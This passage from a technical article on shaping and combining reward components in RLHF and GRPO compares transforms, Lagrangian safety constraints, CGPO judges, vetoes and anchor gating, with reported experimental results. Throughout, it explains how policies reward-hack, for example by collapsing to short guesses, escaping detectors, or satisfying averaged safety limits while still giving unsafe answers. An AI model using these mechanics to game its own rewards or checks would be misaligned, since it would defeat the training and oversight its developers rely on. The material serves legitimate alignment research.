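| 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.02 |

Improving a poor output from −4 to −2 adds 1.89, while improving a good one from 2 to 4 adds 0.11.

The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. The policy that maximises a reward $u$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{u/\beta}$ and then rescales. At $\beta = 1$, the transformed reward makes this multiplier equal to the probability that the output is good. Suppose two outputs beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Training on raw scores multiplies the second output's probability relative to the first by about ten, although a reader would hardly notice the difference and the scorer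 probably can't measure it. The transform reduces this factor to 1.01.

The sum of the logarithms of probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If the judgements on different components are independent for a given output, the sum of the transformed scores is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the output is good on every component.

| | Probability of being good on A | Probability of being good on B | Sum of raw scores | Probability of being good on both |
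|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced output | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided output | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them favours neither output. The transformed sum favours the balanced output by a factor of 1.8. Further improvement on B can't close the gap, because the lopsided output's probability of being good on both can't exceed 0.45.

The "and" is soft because a weak component lowers the reward without cancelling it. How well it limits a flaw also depends on the output's initial preference score. Suppose garbled lettering adds 3.5 to an image's preference score. If the image was 1 point above the reference, the transformed gain is 0.30, and a penalty of 1 outweighs it. If the image was 3 points below, the gain is 2.57, and the same penalty is too small to offset it.

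Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 language model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal. The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 answers per prompt, sampled from the starting model. At every KL penalty they tried, the transformed sum improved both qualities together more than the raw sum did. The raw sum usually lost on one of the two, and its results got worse as the policy moved further from the starting model. The evaluator was a larger model that had not supplied the training reward, but it was fitted to the same preference data, so it may share some of the reward models' errors.

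The transform makes no difference for pass-or-fail scores. Li and colleagues applied it to their two binary rewards in a form that turns a fail into −2.13 and a pass into −0.13. Answers that pass neither check, one check or both then total −4.25, −2.25 and −0.25. These totals are evenly spaced, as in a plain sum, so GRPO computes the same advantages. The runs still collapsed. With the brevity reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 12.5% of problems correctly on a single attempt, compared with 11.9% under the plain sum and 31.0% after training on correctness alone.

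### Bounding the reward on both sides

The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), drops the logarithm and uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which stays between 0 and 1. A policy starts close to its reference, where this curve is steepest, so early learning is fast.

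They compared several transforms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. The win rate is measured against the starting model and adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate, % | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
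| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping caps the reward but failed as badly as the raw score, probably because its limits rose with the running mean as the policy's scores increased. When Fu and colleagues tested fixed ceilings separately, lower ceilings gave better win rates. The log-sigmoid result conflicts with the earlier success on helpfulness and harmlessness. The two experiments used different models, data and evaluators, so they don't show which transform is better in general.

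PAR's training reward is also a practical signal for when to stop training. It plateaus, while the raw score keeps climbing even as quality falls. In these runs, the win rate was still high when the plateau began.

The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suspect that PAR works largely by stabilising the second network that PPO trains to predict reward, which GRPO does not have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also undo part of the transform. If PAR is the only reward and every output in a group scores far above the reference, the division enlarges the small differences that remain. In a composite reward, the other components keep the standard deviation large, so those differences stay small. Raising the preference score by one point adds 0.23 to the transformed reward when starting at the reference, but at most 0.011 when starting four or more points above it.

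However, a sum of bounded scores can still let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. An output with PAR scores of 0.3 and 0.95 totals 1.25 and beats one with 0.6 and 0.6, which totals 1.2. The transformed sum of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues would reverse this ranking because it orders outputs by the product of their scores, which is 0.285 for the first output and 0.36 for the second.

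### Stopping each component at its useful limit

A saturating transform levels off around the score of a reference output, but the scorer may stop tracking quality at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) look for the proxy score at which true quality peaks and use it as the target level.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the target level for a single learned reward. It trains policies using PPO without a KL penalty, plots a gold model's scores during training and records the proxy score at which the gold scores start to fall. It repeats this several times and uses the lowest proxy score recorded. If the gold scores peaked at proxy scores of 6.1, 5.4 and 5.8 in three runs, the target would be 5.4.

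A gold model can score the outputs automatically, but a designer who needs human judgements has to pay for them. Three runs with 20 checkpoints each and 200 rated outputs per checkpoint require 12,000 judgements before the real training starts. The search is harder with several components. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the peaks move when component scores are correlated, so a level measured for one component alone may be wrong when the components are combined. They also proposed a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, which saves training runs but still requires measuring true quality throughout.

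Once the target $\theta$ is known, training looks for the policy closest to the starting model that reaches it:

$$\min_\pi D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r] = \theta$$

To solve this, the algorithm maximises $\mu\,(\mathbb{E}[r]-\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}$, raising the multiplier $\mu$ when the average score is below $\theta$ and lowering it when the score is above. Dividing by $\mu$ gives $\mathbb{E}[r] - D_{\text{KL}}/\mu$ plus a constant, which is the ordinary penalised reward with a KL coefficient of $1/\mu$. With one component, the method therefore just tunes the KL coefficient until the average score reaches $\theta$. This may do little more than stopping training at the right moment, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping.

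The advantage over stopping the whole run should appear when the reward has several components, because each has its own multiplier. A spelling score can then keep rising after the aesthetic score has reached its target. But the target is valid only for outputs like those used to set it. Another run could reach a score of 5.4 with different, worse outputs.

### Limiting harm with a Lagrange multiplier

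For some qualities, a designer wants an upper limit on failure, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the standard method for language models. It collects separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm, trains a reward model $r$ on the first and a cost model $c$ on the second, and solves

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

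The limit $d$ is meaningful only if the cost has a natural zero, and scores fitted to comparisons don't have one. Annotators therefore also label each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how terms in the training loss then push the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones.

The constraint becomes part of the reward through a multiplier $\lambda$:

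$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r - \lambda\,(c - d)\big]$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that take images as input, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_k$$

where $J_k$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 1, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $d = 0$, and the average cost in three successive rounds is 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4. The last two columns give $r - \lambda c$ for a cautious answer with reward 1 and cost −1, and for a risky one with reward 3.5 and cost 1.

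| | Calculation | $\lambda$ | Cautious answer | Risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| After round 1 | $1.00 \times e^{0.5 \times 1.00 \times 0.6}$ | 1.35 | 2.35 | 2.15 |
| After round 2 | $1.35 \times e^{0.5 \times 1.35 \times 0.3}$ | 1.65 | 2.65 | 1.85 |
| After round 3 | $1.65 \times e^{-0.5 \times 1.65 \times 0.4}$ | 1.19 | 2.19 | 2.31 |

The risky answer scores higher at first. While the policy's average cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ grows until the cautious answer scores higher. When the average cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks until the risky answer scores higher again. Real runs can swing back and forth like this. Dai and colleagues estimate the cost from a moving average, which lags behind the policy and makes such swings more likely.

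At any moment, the method is still a weighted sum. Dai and colleagues divide it by $1+\lambda$ to keep updates from growing, so at $\lambda = 1.65$ helpfulness has 38% of the weight and harm 62%. They also put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so its strength doesn't change with $\lambda$. The designer chooses a limit instead of a weight, which is often easier to justify because "garbled lettering in at most 2% of images" means more to most people than a penalty of 1.7.

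### A limit on the average

A policy can satisfy this constraint while producing unsafe outputs. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which is within a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls an answer safe only if its own cost is at most zero, so 10% of these answers are unsafe. The negative costs of very cautious answers to harmless questions offset the positive cost of a dangerous answer to another question. Averaging $\max(c, 0)$ instead would prevent this, since the safe answers would count as 0 and the average would be 0.5, above the limit.

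Later methods change other parts of the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide one. Such a guarantee needs a margin for sampling error. In the example, the costs have a standard deviation of 1.8. With 50 test answers averaging −0.4, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the average is about +0.02, so the model fails. With 100 answers and the same average, the bound is −0.10 and the model passes, although one answer in ten is still unsafe, because the test covers only the average cost.

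*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation. It also describes RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs and so addresses the averaging problem more directly, and SafeDPO (2025), which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the moving multiplier. All of these methods limit what a cost model measures, so they do not constrain harm that the cost model misses.

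This work concerns models that write text, but the formulas could also be used on image generators, with a detector supplying the cost. Pareto-guided optimal transport (PG-OT), a 2026 method for combining rewards in text-to-image models, takes a different approach. In Li and colleagues' adaptation for language models, an output loses reward according to its distance from the nearest output on the Pareto front, the set of outputs in the group that no other output matches or beats on every component. An extreme score on one component earns nothing beyond a place on the front. With pass-or-fail scores, however, a short wrong answer and a long correct one are both on the front if no answer is short and correct. In Li and colleagues' tests, PG-OT collapsed with both mathematics rewards on all four Qwen and Llama models. This is weak evidence about image generators, because image scores are mostly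 continuous.

### A multiplier that did not prevent collapse

Li and colleagues also adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' method to the two mathematics rewards. They trained on correctness plus $\nu$ times the auxiliary reward and required at least half the answers to earn the auxiliary reward. After each batch, with $q$ the share of answers that earned it, the multiplier became

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - q)\}$$

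starting from 0.5. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness alone | Equal-weight sum | With multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.140 |
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.222 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
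| Negative answer | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.939 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Negative answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.089 |

These results are mainly evidence against the adaptation. The constraint sets a minimum for the auxiliary reward but none for correctness. At the start, few answers earn the auxiliary reward, so the multiplier rises and pushes the policy towards the shortcut. With the negative-answer reward, meeting the minimum requires wrong answers. Only about 5% of problems have a negative answer, so a policy that gives negative answers to half of all problems must get at least 45% of all problems wrong.

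Once nearly all answers earn the auxiliary reward, $\nu$ falls by 0.025 per batch and reaches zero in about twenty batches. Training then continues on correctness alone, but the Qwen models did not recover. With the brevity reward, they were still producing guesses of about nine tokens at the end of the run, probably because GRPO can't reinforce written-out solutions if the policy never produces any. The multiplier also can't go below zero, so it never penalised the guesses. The original method stops components at levels measured against true quality, whereas 0.5 was an arbitrary choice.

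The one exception was the brevity reward with the Llama models, both of which kept their single-attempt accuracy above 0.6, compared with 0.77 for training on correctness alone. With the plain sum, the smaller Llama's accuracy fell below 0.3, which is no better than guessing, so letting the multiplier fade may have helped in this case.

A fairer test would maximise brevity subject to a floor on accuracy. The multiplier would then raise the weight on correctness while accuracy was below the floor. With GRPO, this might still fail on hard prompts, because the multiplier has no effect in a group with no correct answer. Dai and colleagues used PPO, so their results don't show whether a multiplier works with GRPO.

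### Constraints on every output

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) drops the multiplier and applies the constraints to each answer. Its method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), sorts prompts into five tasks, including general chat, mathematics and code, and requests with harmful intent. Each task uses one of three reward models and its own selection of judges, which the paper calls a mixture of judges. One helpfulness model serves three of the five tasks. Some judges apply fixed checks, such as running a program's unit tests or matching a final answer. Others are language models that look for factual errors, unsafe content or needless refusals.

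In the policy-gradient version of CGPO, an answer that passes every judge for its task receives a reward of $\sigma(r - r_{\text{base}})$, where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the score of a baseline answer to the same prompt. This has the same form as PAR. An answer that fails any judge receives zero, which makes the judges per-output vetoes. Suppose three answers have sigmoid scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the first fails a judge. The rewards become 0, 0.7 and 0.4, and subtracting their mean leaves −0.37, +0.33 and +0.03, so training discourages the answer with the highest score. CGPO also multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer's probability rises relative to its probability under the starting model, and that reaches zero at a set limit.

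A second version fine-tunes on the best passing answer, and a third trains on pairs of the best passing answer and the worst failing one. Xu and colleagues compared all three with PPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the last two rows.

| Test | Before training | PPO | CGPO, policy gradient | CGPO, best answer | CGPO, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
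| AlpacaEval-2 (chat) | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult chat) | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval (code), no worked examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four worked examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Needless refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The abstract reports a 7.4% gain over PPO on AlpacaEval-2, which doesn't match the result for any version. The 12.5% gain on Arena-Hard comes from the best-answer version and the 2% gain on MATH from the policy-gradient version, so no single model achieved all the reported gains.

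The largest difference is in code, where PPO's score fell almost to zero without worked examples but mostly held up with them. The model had therefore probably stopped writing answers in a usable form rather than lost the ability to program. PPO also used one merged reward model for all tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the judges. Xu and colleagues isolated it in a separate run by removing the judges from the policy-gradient version and changing nothing else. Its scores on code without examples fell sharply after 180 steps, much as PPO's had, and its gains in mathematics shrank.

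The policy-gradient version refused harmless requests least often but had the most safety violations, 5% compared with 3% for PPO, even though a safety judge checked each answer during training and vetoed some. The version trained on pairs had the fewest violations but refused six times as many harmless requests.

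## Cancelling reward when a check fails

CGPO cancels the entire reward for an output if any judge rejects that output. Other rules cancel only part of the reward, or cancel it only when the output fails one particular check, so they reinforce different outputs.

### Four rules on one group

Suppose a policy generates four images of a shop sign that should read BREAD. A spelling check scores each sign 0 or 1, a preference model scores each image's appeal from 0 to 1, and a detector looks for garbled lettering elsewhere in the image.

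The product veto multiplies the reward by zero if the output breaks a hard constraint. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trained language models on open-ended instructions with

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_j s_j(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the share of rubric criteria that answer $y$ meets, and $s_j(y)$ is 1 if the answer respects the $j$-th anti-hacking constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints also count as rubric criteria. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9 if it misses an ordinary one and 0 if it breaks a constraint. CARE writes new constraints during training, as a later section describes. Li, Song and colleagues cite Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, as earlier work in which a similar veto proved effective.

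The minimum rule sets the reward to the lowest component score, $\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$. With pass-or-fail components, it becomes an all-or-nothing rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the output passes every check and 0 otherwise.

The one-sided veto comes from Ban and colleagues' image recipe. It removes only positive preference reward:

$$\bar z = z - v\,[z]_+, \qquad v = \max_h\, g_h d_h$$

Here $z$ is the preference score, standardised over the training batch so that 0 is average, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For each detector $h$, $d_h$ is 1 if it reports a failure and $g_h$ is 1 if that failure matters for the prompt. $v$ is 1 if any detector reports a failure that matters for the prompt.

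The anchor gate pays for auxiliary components only when the output meets the main criterion, called the anchor. Li and colleagues, who studied how summed rewards collapse, proposed it under the name Trust-Anchored Gating:

$$f = R_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The $R_k$ are the auxiliary rewards and the $\lambda_k \ge 0$ their weights. The division keeps the highest possible reward at 1.

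In the table, the product veto applies to the average of spelling and appeal. The minimum rule counts a clean detector result as 1 and a reported failure as 0. The one-sided veto adds standardised spelling to the preference score, using the group in place of the batch. The anchor gate uses spelling as the anchor and gives appeal a $\lambda$ of 1.

| Image | Spelling | Appeal | Garbled lettering | Plain average | Product veto | Minimum | One-sided veto | Anchor gate |
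|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.21 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | No | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | No | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.88 | 0.60 |

GRPO reinforces images that score above the group's mean. These are B and D under the product veto and the minimum rule. Under the one-sided veto they are A and B, because A loses its reward for appeal but still ranks first on its credit for spelling. Under the anchor gate they are A, B and D. The gate's formula does not include garbled lettering, but it cancels C's reward for appeal because C is misspelled. The two kinds of rule address different problems, and a designer could combine them, for example by letting an image meet the anchor only if its spelling is right and the detector finds nothing.

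### When zero is too high a score

The product veto works only if zero is the lowest possible reward. That is true in CARE, where the rubric score runs from 0 to 1, but not for standardised preference scores. Suppose four images have preference scores of 1.4, 0.3, −0.5 and −1.2, and a detector flags the last one for garbled lettering. Multiplying its score by zero raises it from −1.2 to 0, which moves it from last place to third. A policy could then increase its reward for a poor image by adding garbled lettering to it.

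The one-sided veto avoids this by leaving negative scores unchanged. But cancelling a positive score may not be enough to discourage the output. If the detector flags the first image instead, both vetoes lower its score from 1.4 to 0, which has the following effect.

| Score before the veto | Score after the veto | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (flagged) | 0 | +1.45 | +0.62 |
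| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.31 | +1.14 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.24 | −1.50 |

The group's mean falls to −0.35, so the flagged image still scores above average and training still makes it more probable. Giving it the lowest score in the group, −1.2, would change its advantage to −0.89.

Ban and colleagues deliberately chose the milder rule. If avoiding a failure earned a reward, the policy could raise its score by learning to exploit the detector. Under their formula, a clean image gets no bonus to its score, but its advantage can still rise. In the table, the second image's advantage rises from +0.31 to +1.14 because its strongest competitor has lost reward, although its own score hasn't changed. A later section reports their measurements comparing this veto with an ordinary penalty.

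Vetoes also stop working when a failure is very common. If the veto sets every reward in a group to zero, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In groups of eight, this happens 0.4% of the time at a failure rate of 50%, and 43% of the time at 90%. If only one of the eight outputs passes the check, it gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.1, so training may push hard towards a poor output because no detector flagged it. A veto therefore probably works best if the designer adds it while the failure is still rare.

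### Why the minimum rule failed

The theorem about sums doesn't cover the minimum rule, because an answer that earns only the auxiliary reward gets nothing. Li and colleagues tested the minimum rule and the anchor gate on the two mathematics rewards from the earlier sections. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness alone | Minimum | Anchor gate |
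|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.142 | 0.453 |
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.219 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.387 | 0.494 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.051 | 0.632 |
| Negative answer | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.939 | 0.083 | 0.935 |
| Negative answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.926 | 0.235 | 0.936 |

With the brevity reward, the minimum rule produced the same nine-token guesses as the plain sum, probably because it rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. Before training, 4.9% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers were correct, but only 0.3% were both correct and short. More than nine in ten correct answers therefore earned nothing, and those were the ones that worked the problem out. A bare guess in this run was right about 20% of the time, so guessing kept earning reward.

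Guessing did not maximize reward even under the minimum rule. The model trained on that rule gave answers that were both correct and short 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained with the anchor gate, so the anchor-gate model would have earned more under that rule too. The minimum rule gave the policy no incentive to write long correct solutions, which are the natural starting point for learning to write short ones.

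The negative-answer reward caused a different problem, because the minimum rule could reward a correct answer only on the roughly 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. Li and colleagues give this as the reason the smaller Qwen model stalled at 0.387. The larger one went on to give negative answers 76% of the time. Every answer to the other 95% of problems scores zero, so the reward does not correct a policy that gives negative answers there too.

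The rule does better when a model can already fit its reasoning into the limit. With a 128-token limit, both Llama models trained on the minimum kept a single-attempt accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.77 after training on correctness alone.

### How the anchor gate reverses the incentive

With correctness as the anchor and $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct one earns 1. In the three-action model from the section on sums, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the easy action now has an expected reward of 0.10 and the wanted action 0.505. In general the wanted action leads by

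$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\rho}{1+\lambda}$$

which is positive whenever the wanted action sometimes succeeds ($\rho > 0$) and the two rewards don't always come together ($\eta < 1$). Under those conditions, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO drives the probability of the wanted action to 1 from any starting policy and for any positive $\lambda$.

The proof resembles the one for sums. When the two rewards don't arrive together, the easy action now earns 0, while the wanted action earns $1/(1+\lambda)$ with probability $\rho$. An answer that earns only the auxiliary reward always has the lowest score in its group, so its advantage is never positive, and the cancellation that made small weights ineffective does no harm here. If a group has brief wrong answers and no correct ones, all its scores are 0, so it doesn't contribute to GRPO's policy gradient.

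When the wanted action started at 45%, the gate took 395 updates to bring it to 99%, whereas the plain sum took about 10,000 to bring the easy action to 99%. Convergence can be far slower. With $\rho = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, one starting policy needed 1.2 million updates. The theorem makes the same simplifications as the first theorem and also assumes that correctness is the anchor.

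The value of $\lambda$ matters less than that of an ordinary weight. It affects the advantages only in groups that contain both a short correct answer and a long correct one. At $\lambda = 0$ the gate reduces to correctness alone. As $\lambda$ grows, the reward for a long correct answer shrinks, and with pass-or-fail rewards the gate approaches the minimum rule. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller Qwen model with the brevity reward. Single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone and 0.125 for the minimum rule. At $\lambda = 4$ a long correct answer receives a reward of only 0.2, which was still enough to prevent the collapse.

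### What the gate changed in training

With the brevity reward, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained for correctness alone. Its answers were 44% shorter (175 tokens instead of 310), and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's were 33% shorter. The loss is clearer in single-attempt accuracy, which fell from 0.503 to 0.438 in the larger model and from 0.310 to 0.282 in the smaller one.

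However, the gate didn't make short wrong answers rare. In the larger model, 37.3% of answers were short and wrong (70.5% were short, minus the 33.2% that were short and correct), compared with 8.1% after correctness-only training. A short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long wrong one, so the reward doesn't discourage it, and a habit of brevity learned on correct answers can spread to wrong ones. This would make it harder to judge from an answer's length how carefully the gated model worked.

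Results in programming were better. With the reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, the gated models solved 35.5% and 59.5% of the problems, compared with 32.5% and 59.3% after training on correctness alone. Their programs also ran 14% and 11% faster. The test set has only 185 problems, so the smaller model's higher score may be due to chance.

In mathematics, the gate also worked on Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model, which reached an accuracy of 0.711 on the negative-answer task, compared with 0.044 under the plain sum. When brevity and negative answers were both auxiliary rewards, the gate let the smaller models keep 82% and 90% of the accuracy they reached when trained on correctness alone, while the sum left them with an accuracy of about 0.02.

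The Llama models gained less. With the brevity reward, the gate gave single-attempt accuracies of 0.657 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.627 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both are well below the 0.766 from rewarding correctness alone. The Lagrange multiplier described in the previous section also kept both models above 0.6. Most of their loss seems to come from the demand for brevity, since every method that shortened the answers reduced accuracy.

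### Choosing the anchor

A designer who knows which component matters most can choose it as the anchor. Li and colleagues propose a method for designers who don't know. They train a separate copy of the original model on each component for 300 steps, then choose the component whose copy has moved least from the original. They expect a component with an easy shortcut to pull the policy into behaviour that the original model almost never showed. After choosing the anchor, they discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

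Their measure is the KL divergence per generated token,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_0)\big]}{\text{average length of } \pi_k\text{'s answers}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_k$ the copy trained on component $k$. Dividing by length keeps a copy that writes nine tokens comparable with one that writes three hundred.

The direction of the divergence determines whether it reflects how rare a shortcut was in the original model. Suppose a shortcut makes up 5% of a copy's answers after training. Averaged over the copy's answers, the divergence is 0.26 per answer if the original model took the shortcut once in 10,000 answers, and 0.49 if it did so once in a million. Averaged over the original model's answers, the divergence is about 0.05 in both cases, because the original model hardly ever produces the shortcut.

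In the Qwen experiments, each auxiliary component moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the method selected correctness every time. If the divergence had been measured in the opposite direction, the method would have selected brevity for the 4-billion-parameter model, because the drift was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness.

These were favourable tests, because the auxiliary rewards had extreme shortcuts and the models found none for correctness. A component that gave every output the same score would cause no drift and would be elected, although it measures nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and that the method suits tasks with a single main objective, which an image generator may not have. Correct spelling is a reasonable anchor for a shop sign, but a request for a quiet landscape has no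 comparable pass-or-fail criterion.

### Molecules outside a predictor's reliable range

In molecular design, a veto can address a scorer's uncertainty instead of a known fault. The reward for a generated molecule usually comes from models that predict its properties. DyRAMO, a method by Yoshizawa and colleagues (2025), gives zero reward to any molecule outside the region in which these predictors are reliable. The molecule may be excellent, but its high predicted score is poor evidence of that. Unlike a KL penalty, which depends on the distance from the generator's starting point, this veto depends on where the predictors are reliable.

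Every additional predictor shrinks the region in which a molecule can earn a reward. If three predictors are each reliable for 30% of the molecules a generator proposes, and those regions overlap only by chance, 2.7% of proposals lie in all three. About 80% of groups of eight proposals would contain no rewarded molecule. Widening each region to 60% raises the share of proposals in all three to 21.6% and cuts the share of groups with no reward to 14%, but the reward then relies on predictions about less familiar molecules. A designer has to decide how much reliability to give up for a reward that the generator can learn from.

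### False alarms and missed failures

When a check wrongly flags an output, the output loses whatever reward the veto covers, however good it is. The risk grows with the number of checks. If each of ten checks wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, independently of the others, 18% of good outputs lose that reward.

Random errors do limited damage because they lower the average reward of all good outputs by the same proportion. Systematic errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose images with a sign earn 0.8 and images without one earn 0.6. If a lettering detector wrongly flags 30% of the images with correct signs and never flags an image without lettering, their average reward falls to 0.56, and the policy would learn to leave signs out.

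The gate $g_h$ in the one-sided veto removes one source of false alarms by applying only the detectors relevant to each prompt, which a language model chooses in advance. For example, Ban and colleagues' detector for excessive photorealism should apply to a prompt for a cartoon but not to one for a photograph. The gate can make mistakes. In a related test, two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by whether each called for strict adherence, which decides whether the recipe penalises unrequested additions. They agreed with the classifier on 89.5% of the prompts.

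Missed failures are the opposite error, and training tends to exploit them. If a detector misses a failure 20% of the time at random, a flawed output that would otherwise score 0.95 gets an average reward of 0.19, well below a clean output that scores 0.6. But if one version of the flaw always escapes the detector, that version gets the full 0.95, and the policy will produce more of it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem called verifier failure, in which the judge used in training gives credit for criteria that stronger reference judges reject. A veto that relies on such a judge will miss the same failures.

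### Treating critical failures differently from minor ones

One response to unreliable checks is to reserve the veto for failures that matter most. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, gives partial credit for positive criteria and combines it with credit for the final answer:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{rub}}$$

A confirmed pitfall cancels both parts of the reward. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a correct answer that meets 80% of the weighted criteria receives 0.9, or 0 if it has a confirmed pitfall. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum, the same pitfall would have lowered the reward only by its share of the total weight.

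Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential and additional ones and score each from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 is a failure, and a score from 0.5 up to but not including 1 is a partial success. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Additional criteria never trigger the veto. Repetition loops, mixed languages and excessive length also reduce the reward to zero.

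| Essential criterion 1 | Essential criterion 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | Keeps its weighted sum |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | Zero |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Zero |

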